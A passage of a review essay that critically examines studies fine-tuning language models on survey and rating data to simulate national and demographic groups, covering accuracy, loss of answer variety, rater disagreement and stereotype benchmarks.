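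Tan and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning accentuates biases already present in a model's original training data, so subgroups whose values fit those biases are easier to learn. They did not test this, and their figures give it mixed support. Of all combinations of age and ethnicity, Chinese Singaporeans aged 16 to 24 had the most accurate predictions before fine-tuning but the smallest reduction in error afterwards. The original training data may not be the main source of the problem either. When Ziaei compared countries, a base Llama model showed no difference between Western and other populations in how much its answers varied, but a difference appeared after developers trained the model to follow instructions. This result concerns variety across countries, so it may not apply to accuracy within Singapore.

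A simpler explanation is that the Singapore data are balanced by label but not by ethnicity. Chinese people make up 77% of the respondents, so they are the majority in most subgroups defined by sex, age or religion. The respondent counts imply that about 38 of the 50 training subgroups are mostly Chinese, six are mostly Malay and six are mostly Indian. When a model learns the most common answer among women, or among people in their late twenties, it is usually learning the most common answer among the Chinese members of that group. This could explain why Malays gained less than Chinese people. It does not explain why Indians gained almost as much as Chinese people despite having the same number of subgroups as Malays, unless Indians' answers are closer to the majority's. Nobody has tested this explanation either.

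Unbalanced training data do not always make a model inaccurate. In *Learning from Convenience Samples*, Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small Llama models on deliberately skewed subsets of a German election survey, then used them to predict how a representative sample had voted in 2017. Models trained only on students, who were 6% of respondents, came closer to the national vote shares than GPT-4o or conventional statistical models did. Models trained only on unemployed people, who were 2%, predicted far too many non-voters and were no better than models without fine-tuning.

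The researchers think that fine-tuned models fill in missing groups from what they learned in their original training, but this too is conjecture. The failure with unemployed people may also be due more to the sample's size than its make-up, because fine-tuning on random samples smaller than about 5% of respondents did not beat prompting either. The study reports national totals and overall accuracy, so a model could get the vote shares right while misrepresenting particular groups.

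If balance is not enough, another option is to train the model further on the groups it predicts worst. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, did this with the five personas that a Polish model predicted worst, out of 63 from three countries. Predictions improved for all five, and the model's average error fell by 16.8%. But the worst predictions shifted from Americans to elderly Chinese people.

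## Experiments across countries

Interviewers for the World Values Survey (WVS) ask the same questions in dozens of countries, so researchers can train a model on some countries and test it on others. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025), Cao, Liu and colleagues trained seven open models on the answers that people in 46 countries gave to 150 questions. They held back eight African countries, eleven middle-income countries and a block of questions mostly about politics.

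Cao and colleagues asked models how someone from a named country would answer. They trained each model to move its probability for each option towards the share of people there who chose it, much as Suh and colleagues did with American groups. As a check, they repeated every test with a randomly chosen wrong country in the prompt. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance for one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

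| Test | Before training | After training, wrong country named | After training, right country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| African countries, familiar questions | 0.139 | 0.077 | 0.060 |
| Middle-income countries, familiar questions | 0.145 | 0.073 | 0.053 |
| Training countries, new questions | 0.130 | 0.077 | 0.073 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.126 | 0.082 | 0.080 |
| Middle-income countries, new questions | 0.141 | 0.071 | 0.067 |

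Training more than halved the distance for new countries on questions used in training, and reduced it by 37–52% on new questions. The models also improved on Pew's Global Attitudes Survey, which was not used in training. On that survey, Llama's accuracy at picking a country's most common answer rose from 44.6% to 56.8% for the middle-income countries.

But most of the improvement did not depend on naming the right country. Averaged over seven models and five tests, the distance fell from 0.107 to 0.075 with the right country in the prompt and to 0.081 with the wrong one, so about four-fifths of the gain came from learning how people in any country tend to spread their answers. For new questions about African countries, naming the right country made almost no difference to Llama. It made more difference on familiar questions, where the model could use what it had learned about similar countries.

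The trained models also depend on the order of the options. When Cao and colleagues shuffled them, Llama's average similarity to the real distributions (1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence) fell from 0.823 to 0.782. They call this a small reduction, but naming the wrong country lowered the similarity about as much, to 0.786.

All the models' predictions varied less from country to country than people's real answers do. Fine-tuning slightly increased this variation in the base version of Llama but reduced it in the instruction-trained version. The reduction may not matter much, because much of the original variation was probably noise. Before fine-tuning, the instruction-trained version did hardly better when given the right country than when given a wrong one (0.136 against 0.139).

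Cao and colleagues got a higher average similarity with KL divergence (0.823) than with cross-entropy (0.778). If both methods used the full answer shares, the two losses would differ only by a constant, and training should give the same result. Cao and colleagues may have used a cruder target for cross-entropy, such as each country's most common answer, which would fit the poor results Suh and colleagues got from that target. Cao and colleagues treat each country as a single group, so their study provides no evidence about women, the poor or ethnic minorities within a country.

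### Building a chatbot for each culture

Other researchers have used the WVS to change how a model behaves in tasks unrelated to surveys. *CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method that later work tested. The researchers chose 50 WVS questions, had GPT-4 produce reworded copies, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 separately for nine cultures, which they defined by language. Each model cost about $6 to train. About 500 reworded examples worked best, and performance fell with more.

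Each model learns one answer to each question. For Arabic, Li and colleagues averaged the answers from Jordan and Iraq, and for Spanish those from Mexico and Argentina. Their Arabic model is trained to strongly agree that men make better political leaders than women do. Its training data omits the views of Jordanians and Iraqis who disagree, so the method removes differences of opinion within each culture by design. The rewording also introduced errors. One published example changes making one's parents proud to bringing "vanity" to them, although 50 human raters gave a sample of the rewordings an average of 4.6 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning.

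Li and colleagues tested the models on 68,607 texts in the nine languages, mostly by asking whether a text was offensive, hateful, threatening or spam. The separate models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1% on average and roughly matched GPT-4, though they showed no obvious improvement in Korean. A single model trained on all nine cultures gained only about half as much.

It isn't clear that these gains come from cultural values, since recognising spam doesn't require knowing a country's views on family. Li and colleagues observed that GPT-3.5 often avoided giving a verdict by urging respect and kindness or asking for more context, while the fine-tuned models usually gave a clear answer. Training on any set of short, definite answers might have had the same effect.

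Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, found evidence for this explanation. They trained a separate set of added weights, called an adapter, for each of ten cultures, and used the same kind of test. The average score of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 23.8 to 27.2 out of 100, while that of the instruction-trained version fell slightly from 30.0. The share of unusable replies fell from 20% to 15% for the base version and from 21% to 11% for the instruction-trained version. They conclude that the survey data improved the models' ability to follow instructions, but not necessarily their understanding of cultural values.

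They then added Wikipedia articles about each culture to the training data, along with NormAd, a collection of everyday situations and the local norms that apply to them, such as how to show respect to elders at a formal gathering. The table shows the results for three instruction-trained models. "Own-culture score" is the score of a culture's own adapter on that culture's test, divided by the best score any of the ten adapters achieved on it, and averaged over the cultures. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

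| Model | Training data | Own-culture score | Offensive-text score | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | WVS | 0.76 | 29.6 | 42.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | WVS and NormAd | 0.89 | 40.9 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | WVS, NormAd and Wikipedia | 0.76 | 38.2 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | WVS | 0.81 | 39.2 | 45.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | WVS and NormAd | 0.83 | 40.0 | 55.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | WVS, NormAd and Wikipedia | 0.73 | 37.9 | 64.9 |
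| Qwen2.5-7B | WVS | 0.92 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WVS and NormAd | 0.94 | 47.7 | 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WVS, NormAd and Wikipedia | 0.86 | 44.1 | 67.3 |

Adding NormAd raised the own-culture score for every model, but only Llama gained much, and adding Wikipedia as well undid the improvement. Adilazuarda and colleagues take the low scores after WVS training as a sign that survey data alone homogenise cultures. The scores cannot establish this, because ten identical adapters would tie on every test and receive a perfect score of 1. A low score means that an adapter for another culture often does better. The study is therefore good evidence that a country's average survey answers do little to help a model judge what people there find offensive, but weak evidence that training on those answers homogenises cultures.

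The evidence of harm to factual knowledge is also uncertain. On MMLU, WVS training lowered the instruction-trained Llama's score from 45.4 to 42.8 and the base version's from 35.1 to 33.6. The scores after training are averages over ten adapters, which for the base version ranged from 19.7 for Turkish to 48.7 for Bengali. Gemma scored 8.1 when trained only on NormAd. Guessing among four options should score about 25, so the lowest scores probably come from replies in the wrong format. Survey training may also have damaged some knowledge, but the test does not separate that from formatting failures.

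### Higher accuracy with less variety

Ziaei ran the most direct test of whether survey fine-tuning preserves disagreement within countries. The data cover 21 WVS questions in twelve countries, with 15 used for training and six for testing. Five of the countries are Western (Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States), and the other seven are Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. Ziaei tested eleven models without survey training, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and five with it. Each model predicted 10,000 answers, one for each pairing of a real respondent's persona with a test question.

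The most accurate was Tülu 3 70B, which Ziaei trained on the WVS with DPO. Training raised the share of answers it predicted exactly from 49.7% to 57.9%, while its spread retention fell from 0.64 to 0.50. The losses were very uneven across countries:

| Country | Accuracy (%) | Spread retention |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 53.5 | 0.87 |
| Australia | 57.5 | 0.79 |
| United States | 53.1 | 0.73 |
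| Germany | 56.9 | 0.71 |
| Netherlands | 58.9 | 0.70 |
| China | 53.9 | 0.60 |
| Brazil | 51.1 | 0.55 |
| Bangladesh | 62.9 | 0.33 |
| Indonesia | 68.2 | 0.28 |
| Kenya | 51.7 | 0.25 |
| Ethiopia | 66.5 | 0.16 |
| Nigeria | 60.9 | 0.11 |

The model was more accurate for Nigerians than for Americans, but accuracy alone doesn't show that it serves Nigerians better. Its answers for different Nigerians were nearly all the same and had only 11% of the real spread.

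Two questions on which most people agree lower the overall retention figure to 0.50. One is about the importance of family, where retention was 0.23 and the model was right 88% of the time. Losing the little disagreement on that question does no great harm. The other asks whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, on a scale where 1 means never. Retention averaged 0.69 on the remaining four questions, which concern homosexuality, women as political leaders, and confidence in the government and in religious institutions.

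The question about wife-beating shows why the loss can matter. The trained Tülu model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents who were asked the question, and was right 79% of the time. But Kenyan respondents' average answer was 3.44, with a standard deviation of nearly 3. A charity that used the model to simulate Kenyans for a campaign against domestic violence would find no one who condoned wife-beating. GPT-4o also answered 1 every time, without any survey training. Ziaei suggests that models trained on human preferences converge on the socially desirable answer.

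A model can also have a good spread score while often assigning answers to the wrong people. After the same DPO training, Qwen 3.5 9B had an almost perfect retention of 1.02 on this question, but it was right only 63% of the time.

### Where the gap between countries opened

The developers of Tülu 3 built it from the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and released a copy after each stage of training, so Ziaei could see at which stage the gap between Western and other countries appeared. The table gives Wasserstein distance in scale points.

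| Version | Accuracy (%) | Wasserstein distance | Spread retention, Western | Spread retention, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base model | 50.3 | 0.52 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After training on instructions (SFT) | 51.2 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training (DPO) | 49.7 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| DPO version after WVS training | 57.9 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

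Nearly all of the gap in retention appeared when the developers first trained the model to follow instructions, before any training on survey data. The gap was 0.38 after that stage and 0.37 in the version that Ziaei fine-tuned. Fine-tuning on survey data increased this inequality somewhat, to 0.43. It also brought the predicted distributions closer to the real ones, although the base model's predictions were closer still without any survey training.

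The base model may have treated the two groups equally partly because its answers were noisy. They varied more than people's answers do, and random errors would add variety in every country alike. Ziaei did not train the base model on the WVS, which would have shown whether survey data can create a gap without earlier instruction training.

Qwen is an exception to the pattern. Before survey training, its retention differed by at most 0.08 between Western and other countries, and the difference stayed that small after DPO. Supervised fine-tuning on the WVS removed the difference, leaving retention at 0.68 for both groups. It also raised accuracy from 38.4% to 52.9%, while overall retention fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. So survey training can make a model much more accurate with little loss of variety and without favouring Western countries. However, supervised fine-tuning gave a worse Wasserstein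 distance than DPO (0.89 compared with 0.73).

Reinforcement learning did not help Qwen. Rewarding exact matches left its accuracy and spread almost unchanged. Rewarding answers according to how common they were in each country raised accuracy to 47.5% but reduced retention to 0.21, as expected, since a model maximises this reward by always giving the most common answer.

### Why SocSci210 gave a different result

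Supervised fine-tuning on SocSci210 produced answers about as varied as people's, with a ratio of about 1.02. This differs from Ziaei's results partly because the SocSci210 ratio pools answers to every question. Ziaei uses a much stricter test, comparing people from one country answering one question.

The training methods also differ. Ziaei's most accurate model was trained with DPO on preference pairs, with a β that pulls strongly towards the majority's answer. On Qwen, where Ziaei tried both methods, retention fell to 0.62 after DPO and to 0.68 after supervised fine-tuning. Measured by Wasserstein distance, DPO matched whole distributions more closely than supervised fine-tuning did on Qwen, but less closely on both models that Kolluri and colleagues trained.

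Greedy decoding explains little of the loss in the two DPO models. When Ziaei sampled from them at a temperature of 1, only 3.7% of Tülu's answers and 7.1% of Qwen's changed, and retention rose from 0.50 to 0.51 for Tülu and from 0.62 to 0.65 for Qwen. Both models must put nearly all their probability on one answer per question. But Ziaei varied the temperature only for these two models, so Tülu may already have been this overconfident before survey training.

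The test had only six questions, and respondents in many countries answered two of them nearly unanimously, so the averages could look quite different with another set. The personas also contain information derived partly from the questions about homosexuality and women leaders. Without those two questions, Tülu's accuracy rises to 64.2% and its retention falls to 0.43. All the prompts were in English, although many respondents had answered in other languages.

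A model that learned the right distribution of answers for each persona and sampled from it would keep all of the spread, however little the personas revealed. The loss of spread that Ziaei describes therefore comes from particular training and decoding choices, which researchers can change. Ziaei treats the loss as partly inherent in training on personas that do not determine people's answers, and suggests that it would occur with any survey. This explanation relies partly on the mistaken idea that cross-entropy drives a model towards the average answer for each persona.

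The correction also weakens a second argument. Ziaei calculated how varied the answers would be if a model gave the exact average for each persona, and found that Tülu's answers for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya varied less than this. In Nigeria, retention was 0.11, against 0.31 for the averages. Ziaei concludes that the model does not use differences the personas reveal. But greedy decoding returns the most probable answer, not the average. Suppose 70% of one group of Nigerians answer 1 and 30% answer 4, while another group splits 55% to 45%. The averages are 1.9 and 2.35, but the most common answer is 1 in both groups. With greedy decoding, a model that predicted both splits exactly would still answer 1 for everyone.

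### Trying to restore the variety

Ziaei tried to restore the spread by giving each prediction a 95% chance of coming from the trained Tülu model and a 5% chance of coming from Qwen without survey training. On the 8,005 answers kept for this test, retention rose from 0.51 to 0.62 and the Wasserstein distance fell from 0.54 to 0.51, while accuracy fell from 58.3% to 57.0%. Retention rose from 0.13 to 0.36 for Nigeria and from 0.29 to 0.53 for Indonesia, but both remained far below the Western countries.

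Ziaei infers that the lost variety reflects a deep gap in how the model represents these populations. The test can't support such a strong conclusion, because Qwen's answers don't show what Tülu has retained. The test does show that spread retention can rise easily. Replacing about one Nigerian answer in twenty with Qwen's nearly tripled it, even though Qwen is right only 39% of the time, so many of the added answers must be wrong.

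A smaller experiment with GPT-4o suggests that a model's probabilities may contain more information about disagreement than its single answers do. Ziaei asked GPT-4o for the probability of every answer instead of one answer, then drew an answer at random from those probabilities. Across 2,130 predictions, retention rose from 0.61 to 1.34 and the Wasserstein distance fell from 0.63 to 0.57. On the wife-beating question, retention rose from 0 to 1.02. However, accuracy fell by 12 points, and the predictions exaggerated disagreement about the importance of family, with twice the real spread. Ziaei did not test this method on the models trained on survey data.

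### Training on local languages

Prompting a model in English may itself disadvantage some countries. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, asked Qwen2.5-72B whether Jordanians would choose freedom or security if they could have only one. In Jordan, 90% of people choose security, while in the United States 70% choose freedom. The model gave freedom a probability of 100% when prompted in English, but gave security 79% when prompted in Arabic.

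The wider study covers 59 countries, 160 WVS questions and nine open models. Jian and colleagues define representational equality as comparable accuracy across populations and measure it by the coefficient of variation of accuracy across countries, where a lower value means more equality. Models were generally more accurate for countries with higher incomes and more internet use. The most accurate model, GLM-4-9B, was among the less equal. Over 95% of Iraqis say they trust their family completely, compared with about 60% of Americans, but GLM-4-9B predicted about 40% for both.

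Prompting in the local language usually improved accuracy, but did not always make it more equal across groups. In four of the eight models tested, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish speakers benefited fairly evenly. In the other four, the gains went mainly to particular language groups, which then became the groups the models served best.

Training on local-language text is a more lasting way to give a model knowledge of a country, but earlier work suggests that its effects are hard to predict. In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) fine-tuned small multilingual models on the Bible, the Quran, Wikipedia and news articles, then asked them World Values Survey (WVS) questions in 13 languages. Training on just 2,000 sentences changed between 7% and 43% of the answers. On average, only 14% of the changes were unique to one training language, so most depended little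 on the language of the text.

Jian and colleagues studied six versions of Llama-2-7B that their developers had trained further on Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Thai or Turkish text. Average accuracy rose for all six language groups, but not for every country or question. The Arabic version improved by 3.4% for Morocco and 0.9% for Egypt, but became 1.2% worse for Jordan. Text in a shared language is evidently not necessarily equally relevant to everyone who speaks it. The study compared each version with a Llama model that had no such extra training. Given what Choenni and colleagues found, a comparison with a model trained further on an unrelated language would have shown more clearly how much the local language contributed.

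Developing a model in a country does not ensure that it represents the people there. Czolgowski and Iyasele had three models predict how important people would say God is in their lives, on a scale from 1 to 10. The Chinese-built Qwen3-4B did worst on Chinese people. Targeted training moved the worst errors from Americans to elderly Chinese people, possibly because the study tested only this one question. Americans' average answer is 6.7 and Chinese people's is 2.8, so training on American personas could improve predictions for Americans simply by raising the model's answers for everyone.

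Adding survey data to the prompt helped more than training on local-language text. Jian and colleagues told each model how the group had answered three related WVS questions, which improved accuracy and equality for most models. When a simple keyword search chose the three questions, GLM-4-9B's coefficient of variation fell from 0.049 to 0.026. This method needs real answers from the group, so it cannot help people who have not been surveyed.

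Preference training, which developers use to build assistants, did not bring the same benefit. Jian and colleagues trained five models on pairs of replies to users, using both DPO and reinforcement learning. Either people or an AI model judged which reply was better. Most of the resulting models predicted WVS answers no more accurately than before, and in most cases equality between countries stayed the same or got worse. Human judgements generally preserved accuracy better than AI judgements, but they did not consistently improve equality.

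## Effects on how assistants answer and treat people

A model that predicts survey answers well may not treat people well as an assistant. The Singapore experiments suggest that skill at choosing survey answers carries over only weakly even to explaining a persona's views in words.

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) found in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* that survey-style training can nevertheless change how a model judges people's conduct. They created 594 statements expressing ten basic values, such as security and conformity, and had three open models rate each statement from 1 to 6. For each value, they trained a copy of the model to give that value's statements the lowest rating and keep its original ratings for the other nine. They then tested the copies on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In one post, the writer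 has refused to lend a large sum to a struggling friend for fear of getting back into debt. A model trained to rate security as unimportant should be more likely to fault the writer.

On average, the verdicts of all three models moved in the expected direction, by 5, 11 and 19 points on an index of how far the probabilities shifted. The effect varied greatly between values and models. For security, it was 61 points in Qwen but only 12 in Llama, and for conformity no model moved in the expected direction. Nie and colleagues set the ratings to an extreme themselves, whereas real people's answers are more mixed and would probably change a model less. But the result suggests that training an assistant on a population's survey answers may also alter the advice it gives to everyone.

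### Whose ratings a model learns from

A more direct way to change an assistant is to train it on people's ratings of its replies. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five replies for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and gender stereotyping. All the prompts concerned gender. The replies came from a model without safety filters, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as a particular kind of person, such as someone empathetic or someone who believes in patriarchy.

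Ali and colleagues write that men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did, but the 18% is a difference in odds. If 40% of women called a reply toxic, about 35% of men would. Black raters' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44% above White raters'. If 40% of White raters called a reply emotionally aware, about 49% of Black raters would.

The researchers then used DPO to train separate copies of seven small open models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the new replies, with average scores ranging from 0 to 1.

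| Groups compared | Quality rated | How the groups rated the original replies | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Toxicity | Men's odds of a higher rating were 18% lower | Women's feedback gave 0.035 less toxicity |
| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | Conservatives' odds of a higher rating were 27% higher | Liberals' feedback gave 0.049 more awareness |
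| White and Black raters | Emotional awareness | Black raters' odds of a higher rating were 44% higher | White raters' feedback gave 0.046 more awareness |

In each case, the model scored better when trained on the stricter group's ratings. A plausible reason is that lenient raters approve of replies that strict raters reject, so a model trained on lenient ratings keeps producing those replies.

The score is based on GPT-4o-mini's ratings of emotional awareness, which may be closer to White raters' views than to Black raters', so it doesn't show that Black people's feedback makes an assistant less caring. Occhipinti and colleagues audited other instruction-trained models and found that the models' ratings of texts matched White raters' more closely. Ali and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini against two human experts on 50 replies and found 85% agreement, but only asking Black users would show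 whether they prefer the model trained on White raters' feedback.

Raters within the same group also often disagreed with each other. Their agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The training sets were small as well. For example, the study's 138 Black raters could supply at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness.

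Training on any of the ratings had a much larger effect than the choice of whose ratings to use. Training on the full set of toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between training on women's and men's feedback. Still, if a developer pools everyone's ratings, the largest groups have the most influence. In this sample, 68% of people were White, 73% were 40 or younger, and 54% were liberal or fairly liberal. Only 4% were over 60, and 18 people used they/them pronouns, too few to train a separate model on their feedback.

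### Keeping or averaging away disagreement

About three people rated each reply, and they disagreed on about 85% of replies. Developers often reduce such ratings to a single label before training. Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling the disagreement:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
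| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| The first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters contains useful information, and that majority voting weakens training by suppressing minority perspectives.

The amount of data could explain part of this. Raters gave 5,475 individual toxicity ratings to 1,761 replies and agreed unanimously on perhaps 260 of those replies, so the model trained only on unanimous ratings had about a twentieth as many examples as the model trained on all of them. But quantity cannot be the whole explanation, because averaging also leaves one rating per reply and worked almost as well as keeping them all.

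Averaging might have worked for two reasons. The first is that it gives a lone dissenter some influence over the final rating. If two people give a reply a 1 for toxicity and a third gives it a 5, the majority's rating is 1 but the average rounds to 2. The second is that an average of three ratings is less noisy than a single rating, which would be true even if the dissent had nothing to do with anyone's social group. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. It also measured only the toxicity of the replies, so it does not show that the trained models served dissenting raters any better.

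The rating scale made a smaller difference. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for a three-point scale and 0.198 for a yes/no scale. The researchers created the shorter scales by merging points on the five-point one. They also dropped neutral ratings from the yes/no version, so the model trained on it had less data.

When Ali and colleagues trained models on the toxicity and emotional-awareness ratings together, toxicity fell by 0.159, about a third less than with the toxicity ratings alone. Emotional awareness improved no more than it did with its own ratings alone. The researchers argue that inclusive methods make models safer. Their results on disagreement give this some support, but their comparison of groups does not, because the models trained on feedback from men, conservatives and Black raters scored worse than their counterparts. A developer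 who wanted only the best scores from GPT-4o-mini would therefore have a reason to exclude those raters.

### Learning from behaviour instead of stated opinions

Ratings are expensive, so some researchers have turned to records of what people do. *ALPHA* (Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama models on 50 million examples built from 1.5 million advertisements on Facebook and Meta's other platforms. Meta publishes a breakdown of each ad's audience by age, gender and US state. The models learned to predict which group an ad appealed to most, write ads for a given group, and rewrite an ad that appealed to one group so that it would appeal to another.

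The idea depends on groups that behave similarly also holding similar opinions. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that, across pairs of regions, similarity in ad audiences correlated strongly with similarity in answers to Pew surveys (0.87). The correlation was weaker across pairs of age and gender groups (0.65).

The models were tested on survey questions but not trained on any survey answers. The table compares each model with the chat version of Llama it started from. The first two measures are out of 100. Skew measures how unevenly a model matches opinion in different countries, and lower is better.

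| Starting model | Match with US public | Match with US groups | Skew between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 83.6 → 85.2 | 79.1 → 82.0 | 2.20 → 1.43 |
| Llama-2-13B | 81.2 → 85.8 | 81.1 → 83.5 | 1.96 → 1.49 |
| Llama-2-70B | 85.1 → 86.7 | 82.4 → 83.2 | 2.20 → 1.67 |
| Llama-3-8B | 83.9 → 85.2 | Not reported | 1.59 → 1.89 |

Training improved the match with American opinion every time. It also made the match more even across countries for the three Llama 2 models, but less even for the newer Llama 3 model. The match with US groups is an average, so it could rise even if the match worsened for some groups. The advertising data contain no labels for race, religion or income, so a model could learn about those groups only indirectly.

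The data also reflect advertisers' targeting as well as people's interests, because targeting affects who sees an ad. The researchers acknowledge this, but they corrected only for group size, not for targeting. If employers mostly show ads for engineering jobs to men, the model will learn that men are more interested in engineering. Rewriting a "male" ad as a "female" one could likewise teach a model stereotypes, though the researchers did not test for this.

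*ALPHA* cites a finding in its introduction that chatbots advised women and minorities to ask for much lower salaries than equally qualified white men, with gaps of up to $120,000. But its benchmarks cover opinions and cultural knowledge, so they do not show whether training on ads would make salary advice fairer.

### Why simulated people are weak evidence

Another way to avoid the cost of recruiting people is to simulate them. In *Who Benefits from Alignment?*, Berber and Oğuztüzün created 5,000 synthetic "villagers" with personality traits, and with ages, incomes and education levels drawn from US census figures. Each villager had a preferred and a rejected reply to each of ten everyday problems about money, work or relationships. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on all 50,000 pairs, then measured how much closer its replies came to each villager's preference.

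An assistant trained on everyone's combined preferences may suit some people better than others. Villagers gained 0.075 less on relationship problems than on financial ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. More educated villagers gained more on relationship problems, but only by 0.0019 for each unit of education. Age and income made no clear difference. Even very small effects are statistically significant in a sample this large, and researchers can make a synthetic sample as large as they like.

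The main problem is that Llama-3 generated the villagers' preferences, was trained on them and then judged the results. Census figures make the mix of villagers realistic, but the opinions of an "educated villager" are still the ones Llama generates for an educated person. Such persona prompts often oversimplify or misrepresent real groups, so the education effect may only show which of its own personas the model can most easily satisfy. Berber and Oğuztüzün repeated the judging with the villagers' profiles hidden or shuffled and got the same pattern. This makes it less likely that the profiles influenced the judge, but the preferences still came from Llama, and the researchers recommend checking them against human data.

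### When human data add hostility

A study of older models shows that data from real people can make a model more hostile. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) had models complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are", and used another model to classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. They fine-tuned small models from the GPT-2 and BLOOM families on Twitter posts by American Republicans and Democrats.

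This training raised the odds that a sentence was negative from 82% higher for "They are" than for "We are" to 550% higher. One model trained on Republican posts wrote "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America." Favouritism towards "we" grew too, with the odds of a positive sentence rising from 86% higher for "We are" than for "They are" to 361% higher.

Hu and colleagues then removed half of the positive "we" sentences and half of the negative "they" sentences from the training data, which helped only slightly. Removing all of them brought GPT-2's bias back to its original level or lower, so the hostility came from particular content in the posts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

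Survey answers are usually much less heated than partisan posts. But surveys include questions about how people feel towards immigrants, other races and political opponents, so a developer who trains an assistant on the answers may need to filter out the hostile ones too.

### Whether gains reach tests of stereotyping

The obvious way to find out whether survey fine-tuning makes an assistant less prejudiced is to run a standard stereotype test on the same model before and after training. None of the survey fine-tuning experiments described so far did this, and such a test is hard to find elsewhere, though one may exist. Ali and colleagues had the data for something close to it, 5,475 ratings of gender stereotyping, but they trained and tested their models only on toxicity and emotional awareness. In the stereotyping data, men's odds of giving a higher rating were 21% lower than women's.

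The closest evidence comes from models trained on other kinds of data. Several studies use the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), which consists of questions about people from different social groups. For some questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the model should choose "unknown". A model is biased if it repeatedly picks the person who fits the stereotype instead.

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot's behaviour and vote on them. They trained one model on the most widely supported rules and another on rules from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The model with the public's rules showed less bias on the BBQ benchmark across nine social categories and was equally good at language and maths.

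To choose the rules, Huang and colleagues sorted the voters into two groups by opinion and scored each rule by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. A rule with 70% support in both groups scores 0.49, while one with 90% support in one group and 40% in the other scores 0.36. This scoring protects a large dissenting group, but a small minority within either group has little influence, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but the recruitment company could not track race.

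The result may not extend to training on people's own opinions. Someone who distrusts a minority may still want a chatbot to treat everyone fairly. If so, asking people what rules a chatbot should follow could reduce bias even where training on their opinions would increase it.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) also reports good results on BBQ. Its fine-tuned model correctly answered 97% of the questions whose text did not contain the answer. When it named a person, 57% of its choices went against the stereotype, compared with 37% for OpenAI's o1-preview. But the fine-tuned model learned from stylised rational and moral preferences, not people's answers.

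A clear gain on one test may not carry over to another. In *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025), models chose stereotyped options less often on the StereoSet benchmark after fine-tuning, but did not improve on all parts of CrowS-Pairs, another stereotype benchmark.

How material is presented to a model can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used an existing dataset that pairs 2,019 tweets in African-American Vernacular English with Standard American English versions expressing the same intent. Three models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. They generally rated the standard versions higher on good traits and lower on bad ones, even when no label identified the dialect. The differences were larger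 when a model was given both versions together, by about 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3.

Kondapally and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give each African-American version the rating it had originally given the standard version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap shrank for half of the traits, although the paper is inconsistent about which ones. When it compared tweets side by side, the gap shrank for only four traits (determination, sophistication, rudeness and aggression) and grew for the other eight, including intelligence and laziness.

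Side-by-side comparisons didn't improve reliably, perhaps because the model was trained only on single ratings. But an employer who uses a model to shortlist applicants is making that kind of comparison. Those ratings came from the model itself, not from a survey, but survey fine-tuning could have the same weakness, because it usually trains a model to answer for one person or group at a time. A model might learn to describe Black and white Americans' opinions equally well and still rank a Black applicant lower for writing in dialect.

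## Whether survey data can speak for marginalised groups

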